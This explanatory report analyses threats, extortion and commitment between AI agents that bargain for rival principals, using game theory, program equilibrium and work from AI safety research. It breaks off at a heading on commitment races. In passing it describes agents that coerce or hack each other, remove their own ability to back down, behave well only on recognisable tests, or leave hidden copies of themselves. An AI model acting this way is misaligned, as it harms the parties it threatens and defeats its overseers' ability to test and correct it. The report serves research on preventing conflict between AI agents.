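# Threats and Commitment Between AI Agents, and the Danger of Mismatched Priors

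## Agents, threats and the game used throughout

In game theory, a threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies with a demand, where carrying out the harm would also hurt the party making the threat. Kidnappers, ransomware gangs and nuclear powers all make such threats. Advanced AI agents might too, if they bargain on behalf of rival companies or states. A successful threat transfers something of value from one side to the other and need not destroy anything, but a failed one can leave both sides worse off than if nobody had made it. The damage could be very large if the agents control a great deal.

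*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on this and related problems for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. The agenda concerns transformative AI, which Clifton, following Holden Karnofsky, defines as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on AI's effects, it covers both a single powerful agent with broad goals and a set of narrower tools that people direct. Clifton thinks cooperation could fail disastrously in either case.

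### Why AI agents would be on opposite sides

An AI agent acts for a principal, meaning the person, company or state whose interests it serves. There will probably be many principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to expect many agents as well. Training a leading system costs a lot but copying it costs little, so developers can spread the expense over millions of instances. Agents that act on their own and adapt have an advantage over systems that wait for a human, so competitors have a reason to adopt them. The more agents are at work, the more often they will interact.

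Agents can come into conflict even when each is loyal to its principal. If two states want the same territory, two perfectly loyal agents acting for them will have the same dispute. Hammond and colleagues make this point too, and say the conflict could include coercion and extortion, for example when one agent hacks another system to limit its resources.

Clifton suggests that AI agents may differ from humans in their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model other agents. It's not obvious that any of these abilities makes conflict less likely. An agent that can bind itself to honour a settlement can probably also bind itself to punish a refusal. A threat could target the other agent's resources or whatever that agent's principal values most, and Clifton suspects that the second kind would be much worse.

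### Some vocabulary

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which each party's outcome depends partly on what the others do. Chicken is a standard example. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10.

Those numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is by each player's own standards, so the crash has a payoff of −10 for each driver. A strategy is a full plan of action, such as "drive on unless the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. One driver swerving while the other drives on is an equilibrium, since the first would go from −1 to −10 by driving on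 and the second would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving. Chicken has a second equilibrium with the roles reversed, and the drivers can't work out from the payoffs alone which of the two they are in.

A player's type is its private information, such as whether a driver's brakes work. A player's prior is the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, such as a one-in-ten chance that the other car's brakes have failed.

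In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that players often can't make their types known, even when they badly want to. Types matter more as a result. A prisoner tortured for secrets cannot prove that he has none. Nor can a player learn much by imagining himself in the other's place. The father of a kidnapped boy will not learn the lowest ransom the kidnapper would accept by asking what he would accept himself. For threats between AI agents, the type that matters most is whether an agent can really bind itself to carry out a threat. The other agent has to assign a probability to that, and the two agents may start from different probabilities.

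### What counts as a threat

Clifton calls the agent that makes a threat Threatener and the agent that receives it Target. *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* (2023) describes a threat as a response rule: if Target does one thing, Threatener will respond with an action that harms them both. If the threat succeeds, Threatener never takes the action. Because the action would hurt Threatener too, threats have what Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, called a built-in implausibility. Target can see this harm and may doubt that Threatener would follow through. Almost anyone who makes a threat therefore has a problem with credibility, the degree to which others have reason to believe an agent will do what it says.

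An agent that promises a reward takes a loss when the promise works and it has to deliver the reward, whereas an agent that makes a threat takes a loss when the threat fails and it has to carry out the punishment. In practice, Threatener must also make a promise, by convincing Target that complying will spare it. Myerson (2018) points out in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to behave better.

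A warning, by contrast, is a statement to Target about what the speaker would do anyway, out of self-interest. Suppose a company's agent says the company will sue over a broken contract, and suing would make the company money. The statement may well change the other side's behaviour, but the company doesn't need to commit to suing, because it will want to sue when the time comes.

Threats also differ in whether they aim to prevent an action or to bring one about. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, calls the first kind deterrent and the second compellent, and illustrates both with cars. A driver who parks across the road makes a deterrent threat, because whoever comes next must choose whether to collide. A driver who wants to make a parked car move has a harder job, and must drive at it so fast that only the other driver can still avoid the crash. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely,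 but a compellent one needs a deadline and a clear account of how much Target must do. Threatener must also assure Target that meeting the first demand will not lead to a second, which is hard to do in advance. Extortion is compellent, so an AI agent that tries to extort resources from another faces all of these difficulties.

Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, which most later philosophers followed at least in part, counts something as coercion only if the victim gives in. That suits a philosopher who wants to know whether a coerced person is responsible for what they did, but it leaves out refused threats, which are the ones that lead to destruction. This report therefore uses "threat" whether or not the victim gives in.

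### Threats, hard bargaining and the choice of baseline

Threats are hardest to distinguish from ordinary hard bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion works, notes that the two have the same payoff structure. In both, the parties haggle over a payment that would leave each of them better off than the worst outcome, so payoffs alone are not enough to tell a threat from hard bargaining.

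The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a baseline, the situation Target would have been in otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* applies this test to a robber who will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables, and a salesman who will withhold a holiday if the customer doesn't pay. The test is whether the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than what normally happens. People do not normally get hurt for keeping their valuables, so the robber is making a threat. The salesman is making an offer, because people do not normally get free holidays.

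That test depends heavily on what counts as "normal." *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer.

In a hard case from Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day. It is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion became the standard reference, asks instead whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and often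 treats this as a question about rights.

A proposal can count as a threat against a habitual baseline but not against a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention Nozick's companion case, in which a drug dealer will stop selling to a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. If the baseline is regular sales, the dealer is making a threat. If the baseline is a world in which he sells no drugs, which is presumably what morality requires, he is making a nasty offer.

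Two AI agents could easily disagree in this way. Suppose one company's agent sells computing capacity to another's, and says it will stop selling unless the price doubles. The buyer's agent may see a threat because it takes continued supply as the baseline, while the seller's agent may see only a new price because it takes having no contract as the baseline. If the buyer's principal has built its agent never to give in to threats, the agent will refuse, and a trade that would still have suited both sides may collapse.

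*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a baseline that doesn't depend on morality: the "default option", possibly defined as what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. This fits the idea that Threatener loses utility by carrying out a threat, since an agent with no one to influence would not accept that loss to cause harm. The definition gives odd results in some edge cases. The essay acknowledges that a law punishing bystanders who fail to help in an emergency technically counts as extortion. A formal model avoids the difficulty by stipulating that the outcome in which nobody makes a threat has value 0 and measuring all other outcomes against it.

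### The payoff table

In a 1959 lecture that RAND later reprinted, Ellsberg used a payoff matrix to analyze threats. The victim could resist or comply, and the threatener could accept or punish. Clifton's game closely resembles this one. Threatener demands something from Target, such as a transfer of resources, and decides whether to back the demand with a threat. Target decides whether to give in to threats. Each cell lists Target's payoff first and Threatener's second.

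| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Target gives in to a threat, Target loses 5 and Threatener gains 5. If Threatener carries out a threat, Target loses 10 and Threatener loses 2. If Threatener makes no threat, both get 0 whatever Target's policy is. In the table, Threatener always carries out the threat if Target refuses. Clifton acknowledges that this is a simplification, because by then Threatener would lose 2 by punishing Target and could no longer change Target's decision.

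The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, Threatener threatens and Target gives in. Refusing would lower Target's payoff from −5 to −10, and not threatening would lower Threatener's from 5 to 0. In the other, Target would refuse a threat, and Threatener makes none because threatening would lower its payoff from 0 to −2. Threatener doesn't carry out a threat in either equilibrium. Clifton worries that each agent might play its part in the equilibrium that suits it better. Threatener then threatens, Target refuses, and the outcome is the bottom-left cell.

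That cell is the worst outcome for the two agents together, with payoffs that sum to −12, against 0 in every other cell. It is also the worst outcome for each agent separately, so the conclusion holds even if one agent's payoffs can't be compared with the other's. Target gets −10 there and at least −5 elsewhere, while Threatener gets −2 there and at least 0 elsewhere. Giving in is bad for Target, and arguably unjust, but Threatener gains what Target loses, whereas both lose when the threat is carried out.

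If Threatener expects Target to give in with probability q, making the threat is worth 5q − 2(1 − q) to it on average. This is positive whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29%, so Threatener will sometimes make the threat even when it thinks Target will probably refuse.

### When Target should give in

The table leaves out bluffs. In most real cases Target cannot be sure whether Threatener has bound itself to the punishment or is only talking. Let p be the probability that Target assigns to the threat being real, and suppose that refusing an empty threat costs Target nothing. Then:

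- Giving in is worth −5, whether or not the threat is real.
- Refusing is worth −10 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, which averages to −10p.

Target does better by giving in when −5 is greater than −10p, or when p is greater than 5/10 = 0.5. This number is the concession threshold. If Target puts p at 40%, it expects to lose 4 by refusing and 5 by giving in, so it refuses. At 60%, it expects to lose 6 by refusing, so it gives in. At exactly 50%, it has no reason to prefer either.

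More generally, the threshold is what the target loses by giving in divided by what the target loses if the threat is carried out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with two people, Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob's threshold is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. If he cares only about money and the two will never meet again, he should pay if he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she would press the button if he refused.

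So a threat of greater harm needs less credibility to work, which gives Threatener a reason to enlarge it. If the harm in the table rises from 10 to 50 and the demand stays the same, Target's threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1. *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* observes that there would be no apparent limit to the size of threats if successful ones never led to harm. The risk of error holds a careful strategist back, because the threat may fail or the harm may happen by accident, and then a smaller threat would have been better.

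The threshold also rises with the cost of giving in, which can be larger than the demand itself because paying once may attract others who want to be paid. If their demands raise the true cost of giving in from 5 to 8, the threshold rises to 0.8. If they raise the cost to 10 or more, Target should refuse even a threat it is certain is real. This is one sensible, purely practical reason for a government to refuse to pay ransoms.

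Threatener, for its part, cannot see p. It has to guess which side of the threshold Target is on, and it can guess wrong.

### Where the question comes from

The January 2020 agenda treated carried-out threats as one of several ways cooperation between AI systems could fail. In April 2020, Clifton followed it with a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, about principals who each deploy an agent to act for them. He argued that the principals would need to coordinate on the equilibrium their agents play and the priors those agents hold. His example was a threat that Threatener carries out because the two agents disagree about how credible it is.

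Rohin Shah, summarising the post for his Alignment Newsletter, replied in the comments that such trouble requires agents that do not know who their partner is. He wrote that if even one of them does know, the outcome should be fairly good, and mentioned in passing, as an example, that threats are never executed when everything is deterministic. By deterministic he presumably meant that actions follow from the agents' designs and situation, with no chance or error. Clifton's example doesn't contradict this, since his Threatener misjudges what Target believes. Real agents will probably fall between these two cases, knowing something about each other but not everything.

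## Commitment: how a threat becomes believable

Punishing a refusal leaves Threatener worse off and comes too late to change Target's decision. If both agents can foresee this, Target has nothing to fear, so Threatener has no reason to make the threat. Yet people do pay ransoms and governments do back down, so something must make threats believable.

### Working backwards through the game

The payoff table made punishment automatic, but Clifton also describes a version of the game with three steps. Threatener decides whether to make a threat, Target gives in or refuses, and after a refusal Threatener decides whether to carry the threat out. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, and both agents get 0 if Threatener drops the threat. The way to solve such a game is to start at the end:

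- After a refusal, Threatener gets −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it, so it drops it.
- Target can work this out. It expects −5 from giving in and 0 from refusing, so it refuses.
- Threatener can work that out too. It expects 0 from making the threat, which is no better than staying silent, and slightly worse if threatening takes any effort.

Game theorists call a solution of this kind a subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game from some decision onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the ones that play never reaches.

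Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than subgame perfection. The earlier outcome, in which Threatener threatens and Target gives in, is still a Nash equilibrium if Threatener plans to punish any refusal, but only because Target never refuses, so Threatener never has to choose between −2 for punishing and 0 for not punishing. Subgame perfection also requires the plan to be Threatener's best choice after a refusal, which rules it out because 0 is better than −2.

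Clifton notes that, on this analysis, rational agents in a one-off encounter never carry out threats, because the threats aren't credible. This holds only if Threatener can choose again after the refusal, will never deal with anyone who hears what happened, and cares only about the payoffs in the table.

### Binding, reputation and a disposition to punish

Schelling argued that an agent can gain by limiting its own options. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash. In the threat game, Threatener has to convince Target that it has either removed its option to back down or attached a penalty to doing so.

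Threatener can make its threat believable by leaving a small deposit with a third party, which it forfeits if it backs down. Punishing lowers Threatener's payoff by 2, so any deposit above 2 makes punishment the better choice after a refusal. Target then loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses, so it gives in, and Threatener collects 5 and gets its deposit back. A deposit of 3 would also support a much larger demand, as long as the threatened harm were larger than the demand. Clifton observes that the law typically doesn't let people make such commitments, for instance by publicly asking to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat.

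Reputation can also make a threat believable. Clifton cites Joel Sobel's 1985 work for the point that agents who deal with others repeatedly can become credible by doing what they said they would. Punishing a refusal lowers Threatener's payoff by 2 now, and a later Target who gives in raises it by 5. If Threatener expects just one more encounter, punishing is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success there by more than 40 percentage points. With many encounters ahead, a much smaller increase is enough. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists two requirements for reputation to work: accurate monitoring, so that later Targets find out what happened, and patient players, so that Threatener cares about the future.

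Acquiring a reputation for carrying out threats also does more damage than acquiring a binding device. A device that everyone believes in never has to go off, whereas an agent without a record may have to punish several Targets to establish one.

Finally, Threatener may just be the kind of agent that punishes. The best evidence that people are like this comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. By backward induction, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. Clifton treats a rejection as equivalent to carrying out a threat in the one-shot game, since the responder gives up money to hurt someone who has already decided.

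People don't play as the backwards reasoning predicts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers much more often. In *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, a brain-imaging study, participants rejected 56.7% of offers of €3 out of €10, 75.8% of offers of €2 and 88.1% of offers of €1. The overall rejection rate is presumably low because most proposers know this and offer more. Responders' willingness to punish low offers gets them a good share of the money, but it also makes some deals collapse.

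Oosterbeek and colleagues also found fewer rejections when there was more money to divide. This suggests that people punish less readily when punishing costs them more, but it is weak evidence about conflicts between states or powerful AI agents, where the stakes are far higher than in any laboratory.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares two explanations for the rejections. People may prefer that bad behaviour be punished, or that outcomes be more equal. In that case the payoff table omits some of what they value. If Threatener gets satisfaction worth 3 from punishing a refusal, its payoff from doing so is 1 rather than −2, and subgame perfection predicts that it will punish. Alternatively, anger may override self-interest. Anger would then work as a binding device, perhaps one that evolution favoured because it leads others to treat the angry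 person fairly. The study favours the explanation based on preferences.

An AI agent could end up with either trait. Clifton suggests that agents trained alongside other agents might pick up humanlike habits in games like this, and that humans who oversee AI systems will bring their own. But AI agents lack evolved signals of intention, such as visible anger. If nobody could detect that an agent was vindictive, it would suffer the losses from punishing others without gaining any leverage.

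### What AI may change

An AI agent consists of code and numbers, so another agent could in principle inspect it to check whether it means a threat, which isn't possible with a human. An AI agent might also be able to edit its own decision procedure and delete the part that would reconsider the threat, whereas a human who vows never to back down can still change his mind.

An agent or its principal could also build a successor that cannot back down, and hand control to it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) analyses a benign version of this. The paper calls an AI "moral" if it has no option to defect. A company that openly uses such an AI becomes a credible partner even if nobody knows what its managers want, because others can rely on the restriction instead. Similarly, others wouldn't need to know whether a principal is ruthless to believe a threat that its AI cannot drop.

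Cryptography offers further tools. Before a negotiation, an agent can publish a fingerprint of its strategy, computed so that no one can recover the strategy from it or find a different one that matches. When the agent later reveals the strategy, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the agent chose it beforehand. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can prove that its program has some property without showing the program. Clifton also mentions contracts that computers administer. One of these could hold the deposit described above and release it automatically, so the arrangement wouldn't depend on a court being willing to enforce it.

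### Leskelä's survey of commitment mechanisms

Anni Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, reviews the commitment mechanisms that AI agents might use with each other and finds a serious practical problem with each. She asks whether an agent can get others to predict its behaviour as accurately as it can itself. Ideally, a mechanism would suit many kinds of agreement, would not depend on one way of building AI, and would use fewer resources than the agreements are worth.

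Much early writing on AI safety assumed that advanced agents would have elegant designs that other agents could read. Two such agents might form an alliance by merging their goals. Leskelä objects that developers now get most of their progress by training large systems in complex environments, and the resulting agents are messy and opaque. They may understand each other less well than humans understand each other, since humans share an evolutionary history. An agent could later rebuild itself to be readable, but others would still have to check that it hadn't first changed its surroundings, for example by leaving a less scrupulous copy of itself somewhere.

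Agents that can't read each other could jointly build an arbitrator, a far more capable system with no goals of its own that judges whether each of them intends to keep its commitments. If they all watch the construction, none can easily bias the result. The arbitrator would take a lot of resources, because it would have to stay well ahead of agents that keep improving. But they might need it only for an early, unstable period, until they had made their most valuable agreements. Greater capability also might not be enough. Leskelä points out that people can't predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, and mostly fail to understand even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The arbitrator could have better data, though. Researchers have a map of the worm's connections but not their strengths, whereas an AI agent could hand over every number in its network.

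Networks of trust might let agents verify agreements with fewer resources. Suppose agent A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together. A and C can then verify their agreements through B. Leskelä offers this only as a rough sketch, because the links depend on which agents happen to be similar or to have dealt with each other before.

Automatic devices can make a threat believable without anyone having to understand an intelligent agent. Her examples include Soviet control systems from the Cold War that sensors alone could presumably trigger, and armies that mobilise so many troops that recalling them becomes impractical. But simple devices are rigid. Under nuclear deterrence, details such as odd weather have nearly caused mistaken launches, and a simple trigger can't carry out most of the contracts that agents would want to make. The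 agent that set up the device may also have left itself a way around it. The Soviet systems were also weaker as commitments because their builders told hardly anyone about them.

Principals can also appoint a delegate whose incentives differ from their own. A manager responsible only for keeping a company in the market, not for its profits, will respond differently to a rival's threats than the owners would. This works only if the rival already believes the manager has those incentives, and if an AI delegate is as complex as its principal, its incentives are just as hard to discern. A principal could train a delegate for one negotiation and let the other side watch the training, but a more general agent would probably still have to enforce the result.

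That leaves repeated dealings and the fear of later punishment. Leskelä thinks these provide limited evidence when the stakes rise over time, because an agent that plans to cheat in one decisive encounter will behave honestly in the small ones before it. The winner of a decisive contest may also wipe out its rivals, leaving it no future dealings to protect. The problem might partly correct itself, because if honesty in small encounters persuades nobody, dishonest agents will stop bothering with it, and it will become better evidence again.

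### Programs that read each other

Theorists have mostly studied agents that are completely transparent to each other. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program to act for them. A program can also be a file that other programs read, so each one can base its action on the other's text.

His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In Clifton's version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two ordinary players both defect and get −2. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

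If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by a single character, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

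He then proved the much more general result that any outcome giving every player at least their threat point is the result of some program equilibrium. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, however well the player responds. Each program plays its part in the agreed outcome as long as all the texts match, and if one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish that player.

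Extortion is one of the outcomes that this result covers. Suppose Target can pay 5 to Threatener or keep its resources, and Threatener can inflict a harm of 10 on Target at a cost of 2 to itself, or refrain. Without transparency, paying only costs Target and harming only costs Threatener, so neither acts and both get 0. Now suppose both submit a program with two instructions:

- If the two programs are identical, Target's copy pays and Threatener's copy refrains.
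- If they differ, Target's copy keeps its resources and Threatener's copy inflicts the harm.

When both players submit these programs, Target gets −5 and Threatener gets 5. If Target submits anything else, Threatener's copy harms Target, which then gets −10 at best. If Threatener submits anything else, Target's copy keeps Target's resources and Threatener gets 0 at best. So this is a program equilibrium too. Target's threat point is −10, so the same construction would support a demand of 9. Subgame perfection no longer protects Target, because Threatener has no decision left to make after a refusal.

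Target would submit the paying program only if it expected Threatener to submit the matching one. Programs that never pay and never harm also form an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that if nobody randomises in an equilibrium of the original game, it is also an equilibrium between programs, however much the programs can learn about each other. Transparency adds equilibria without removing these, so it doesn't determine which one the agents will play.

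Exact matching is also a poor basis for a threat. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle, and in the extortion example a Target that intended to pay would still suffer the harm if its program had one stray space. Researchers have looked for programs that respond to what the other program does and ignore how it is written. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes one that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it, much as the strategy "tit for tat" copies an opponent's last move. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that defects unless it finds a proof below a certain length that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates with a copy of itself if the length limit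 is high enough, and no opponent can exploit it.

Language models can already read simple programs of this sort fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even after the researchers removed the informative class names. The models did worse on programs that involve chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but a short Python script is far easier to read than the billions of numbers that make up a modern AI agent.

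### From the code to the act

An agent that perfectly understands another agent's program still may not know whether the program controls what happens. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but neither can be sure that the code's output moves the other robot's finger. Tennenholtz also noted that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select. An agent could also show one program and use another or, as *Conditional Recall* mentions, alter its code after the inspection.

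Partial access doesn't solve the problem if each agent can change what it will do without changing anything the other can observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in this case, the equilibria in which neither agent randomises lead to the same outcomes as if neither could see the other at all. Their example is testing an agent on a set of sample situations. The agent can behave well on all of them and differently everywhere else, so testing deters it only if it can't tell the tests from the real encounter.

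These gaps probably hamper peaceful agreements more than they hamper threats. Threatener only has to raise Target's belief that the code governs the act above the concession threshold, without proving it, and can lower that threshold by threatening a greater harm. Two agents that want to trade can't lower the threshold this way, because raising the stakes of a deal also raises what each loses if the other cheats.

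### Enforceable peace and effective threats

The case for better commitment ability is that many conflicts happen because nobody can guarantee a settlement. If one state expects to grow stronger, it can't easily make a believable promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of this commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased how often conflict broke out. Private information made no significant difference, though Quek tested it in a setting where power was shifting, so it may well matter more elsewhere. Quek also found that Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War fit the experimental results.

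AI could raise the value of such guarantees. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure its adversaries that it would not trample them if advanced AI gave it the power to do so. It could make sacrifices that reveal its intentions or change its incentives, or it could make it difficult or impossible for itself to trample them. These are essentially Schelling's methods applied to a promise, and a state that mastered them could presumably use them to guarantee retaliation as well.

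Leskelä gives a reason to think commitment technology will favour promises over threats. Most of the mechanisms she describes need some cooperation from the other side, which has to inspect code, help build an arbitrator or at least pay attention. A trading partner will gladly do this, but Target has no reason to help Threatener make its threat credible. Similarly, a kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which work well for destructive threats but poorly for complex trade agreements.

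Her argument is weaker if the agents are already open to each other for other reasons. Two agents that have exchanged code in order to trade may find it hard to avoid seeing each other's threats. Clifton makes the related point that transparency can have opposite effects. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device, and can respond before either side has committed. But a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen, so transparency also rewards whoever commits first and may encourage a commitment race.

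Mechanisms that enforce agreements but not threats would help, and courts mostly work this way. Leskelä suggests that agents could give a shared arbitrator a rule against extortion, which most of them should want because extortion destroys value on average. The arbitrator would need a baseline that all the agents accept, which the buyer and seller of computing capacity in the earlier example did not have.

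## Threats between agents that can predict each other

Other agents will believe a threat if they can see that the agent making it has bound itself to follow through. It may seem that they would then give in, so nobody would ever have to carry out a threat. Shah makes a similar claim in passing, that threats are never executed if everything is deterministic and at least one of the two agents knows its partner.

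Shah gave no argument for this, but one is easy to reconstruct. It seems to need four premises:

- Nothing happens by chance, so no threat goes off by accident.
- At least one agent knows how the other will respond to each thing it might do.
- Carrying out the threat is costly to both. Threatener would rather have stayed silent, and Target would rather have given in.
- The agent with the knowledge can still choose, and does whatever is best for itself.

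Threatener carries out a threat only if it has made one and Target has refused. The argument has to show that the knowing agent will avoid this combination. In the running game, there are four cases:

| Agent that can predict | What it foresees | What it does | Payoffs (Target, Threatener) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener | Target would refuse | Stays silent | 0, 0 |
| Threatener | Target would give in | Threatens | −5, 5 |
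| Target | Threatener would punish | Gives in | −5, 5 |
| Target | Threatener would back down | Refuses | 0, 0 |

The outcome in which Target gets −10 and Threatener gets −2 never occurs. The agent being predicted doesn't have to be rational or well informed for this to hold. It might refuse out of spite or punish out of habit, as long as its partner predicts that it will.

The argument doesn't show that the outcome is fair. A Threatener with perfect foresight gets nothing from a Target that is certain to refuse, and a Target with perfect foresight loses 5 to a Threatener that is certain to punish. Foresight lets each of them avoid its worst outcome, but the stubborn agent gets the equilibrium it prefers, so both agents have a reason to become the stubborn one.

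### Agents that have already bound themselves

Suppose a company builds an agent, Target, that never pays under threat, and a rival builds an agent, Threatener, that punishes anyone who doesn't pay. Neither company knows about the other's design. When the agents exchange code, each correctly predicts what the other will do, but neither can still change its own behavior. Target is therefore certain to refuse and Threatener is certain to punish, which leaves them with −10 and −2, respectively.

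*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a similar example. Two agents negotiate over the values of a successor by submitting programs at the same time. One program demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Anyone who read both programs could predict that the device would go off, but by then it would be too late to change either program.

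So an agent has to know its partner before it commits. Shah may well have meant this, since he was discussing principals who could design their agents with the partner in mind. But the claim then covers far fewer cases, because a principal that chooses a policy for its agent today usually can't know about every agent that its own will meet years later.

### A Threatener with an audience

Punishing a refusal can benefit Threatener overall, because it can build a reputation with other potential victims. Suppose that reputation is worth 3 and Threatener loses the usual 2 by carrying out the punishment. Threatener then gets 1 in total from punishing, which is better than the 0 it gets from silence, so it will make the threat even if it knows that Target will refuse.

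Target could still prevent the harm by giving in, which would leave it with −5 instead of −10. But Target may have an audience too. If giving in would attract enough other extortionists to raise Target's total loss from 5 to 12, Target does better to refuse and lose 10. Threatener then carries out the threat, even though both agents are free to choose and each knows exactly what the other will do.

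Both agents could do better by settling in secret. If Target paid 4 and nobody else found out, it would lose 4 instead of 10, and Threatener would gain 4 instead of 1. But secrecy is hard to guarantee, and the openness that lets agents predict each other probably makes it harder.

### A third party that can fight

In the standard theory of war between two states, fighting destroys something, so there is always a settlement that both prefer to war. If the states know each other's strength and resolve, and can keep their promises, they should reach one. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that this can fail with three states.

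In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each state has a favourite point and loses utility in proportion to the distance between that point and the outcome. A state can accept a proposed policy or attack one of the others, and if two states fight, the third can join or stay out. A state's chance of winning is its share of the total strength of those fighting. The winner imposes its favourite policy, and every state that fights loses some utility from fighting. All three states know all of this, and any agreement they reach will hold. An outside rule sets the proposal and picks a peaceful policy whenever one exists.

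With two states, a settlement has to meet two conditions, because each state must prefer it to attacking the other. With three, each state has two possible victims, so there are six conditions, and sometimes no policy meets them all. Suppose that states A, B and C have their favourite policies at 0, 0.1 and 1, that their strengths are 1, 2 and 1, and that war costs them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.25. In Gallop's model:

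- A will attack B if the policy is above about 0.17. A expects the war to leave the policy 0.07 from its favourite point on average, and pays 0.1 to fight.
- C will attack A if the policy is below 0.25. C expects to end up 0.5 from its favourite point on average, and pays 0.25 to fight.
- In each case the state left out gains too little by joining to cover its own cost, so it can't deter the attack.

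No policy is both below 0.17 and above 0.25, so there is always a state that prefers to attack.

Gallop reports that disputes involving more than two states have escalated to war about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for disputes between two states. This fits the model but isn't strong evidence for it, because the most serious disputes may also draw in the most states. Third parties can also keep the peace. Gallop's example is the Taiwan Strait, where the prospect of American intervention leads China to tolerate policies it would otherwise fight over.

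The result applies to disputes about a policy that affects everyone. If three states only have to divide a good between them, a peaceful division always exists. In Gallop's model, states also can't pay each other. In the example above, B could give C a payment worth 0.2 to accept a policy of 0.1. C would prefer this to attacking A, and B would lose 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it expects to lose if A and C fight. AI agents that can easily transfer resources might avoid many conflicts of this kind.

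### When both agents can predict

Shah's claim requires only one agent to predict and adapt. If both can, it's unclear which should adapt. Threatener wants to know whether Target would give in. That depends on what Target expects Threatener to do, which may depend on what Threatener expects Target to do, and so on.

If both predictions are accurate and both agents respond to them, they will reach one of the game's two equilibria, and no threat is carried out in either. But accurate prediction doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Each agent would like the other to adapt, and can try to make it do so by fixing its own policy before learning anything about the other's. If both do this, neither adapts, and Shah's argument no longer applies.

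### Commitment races

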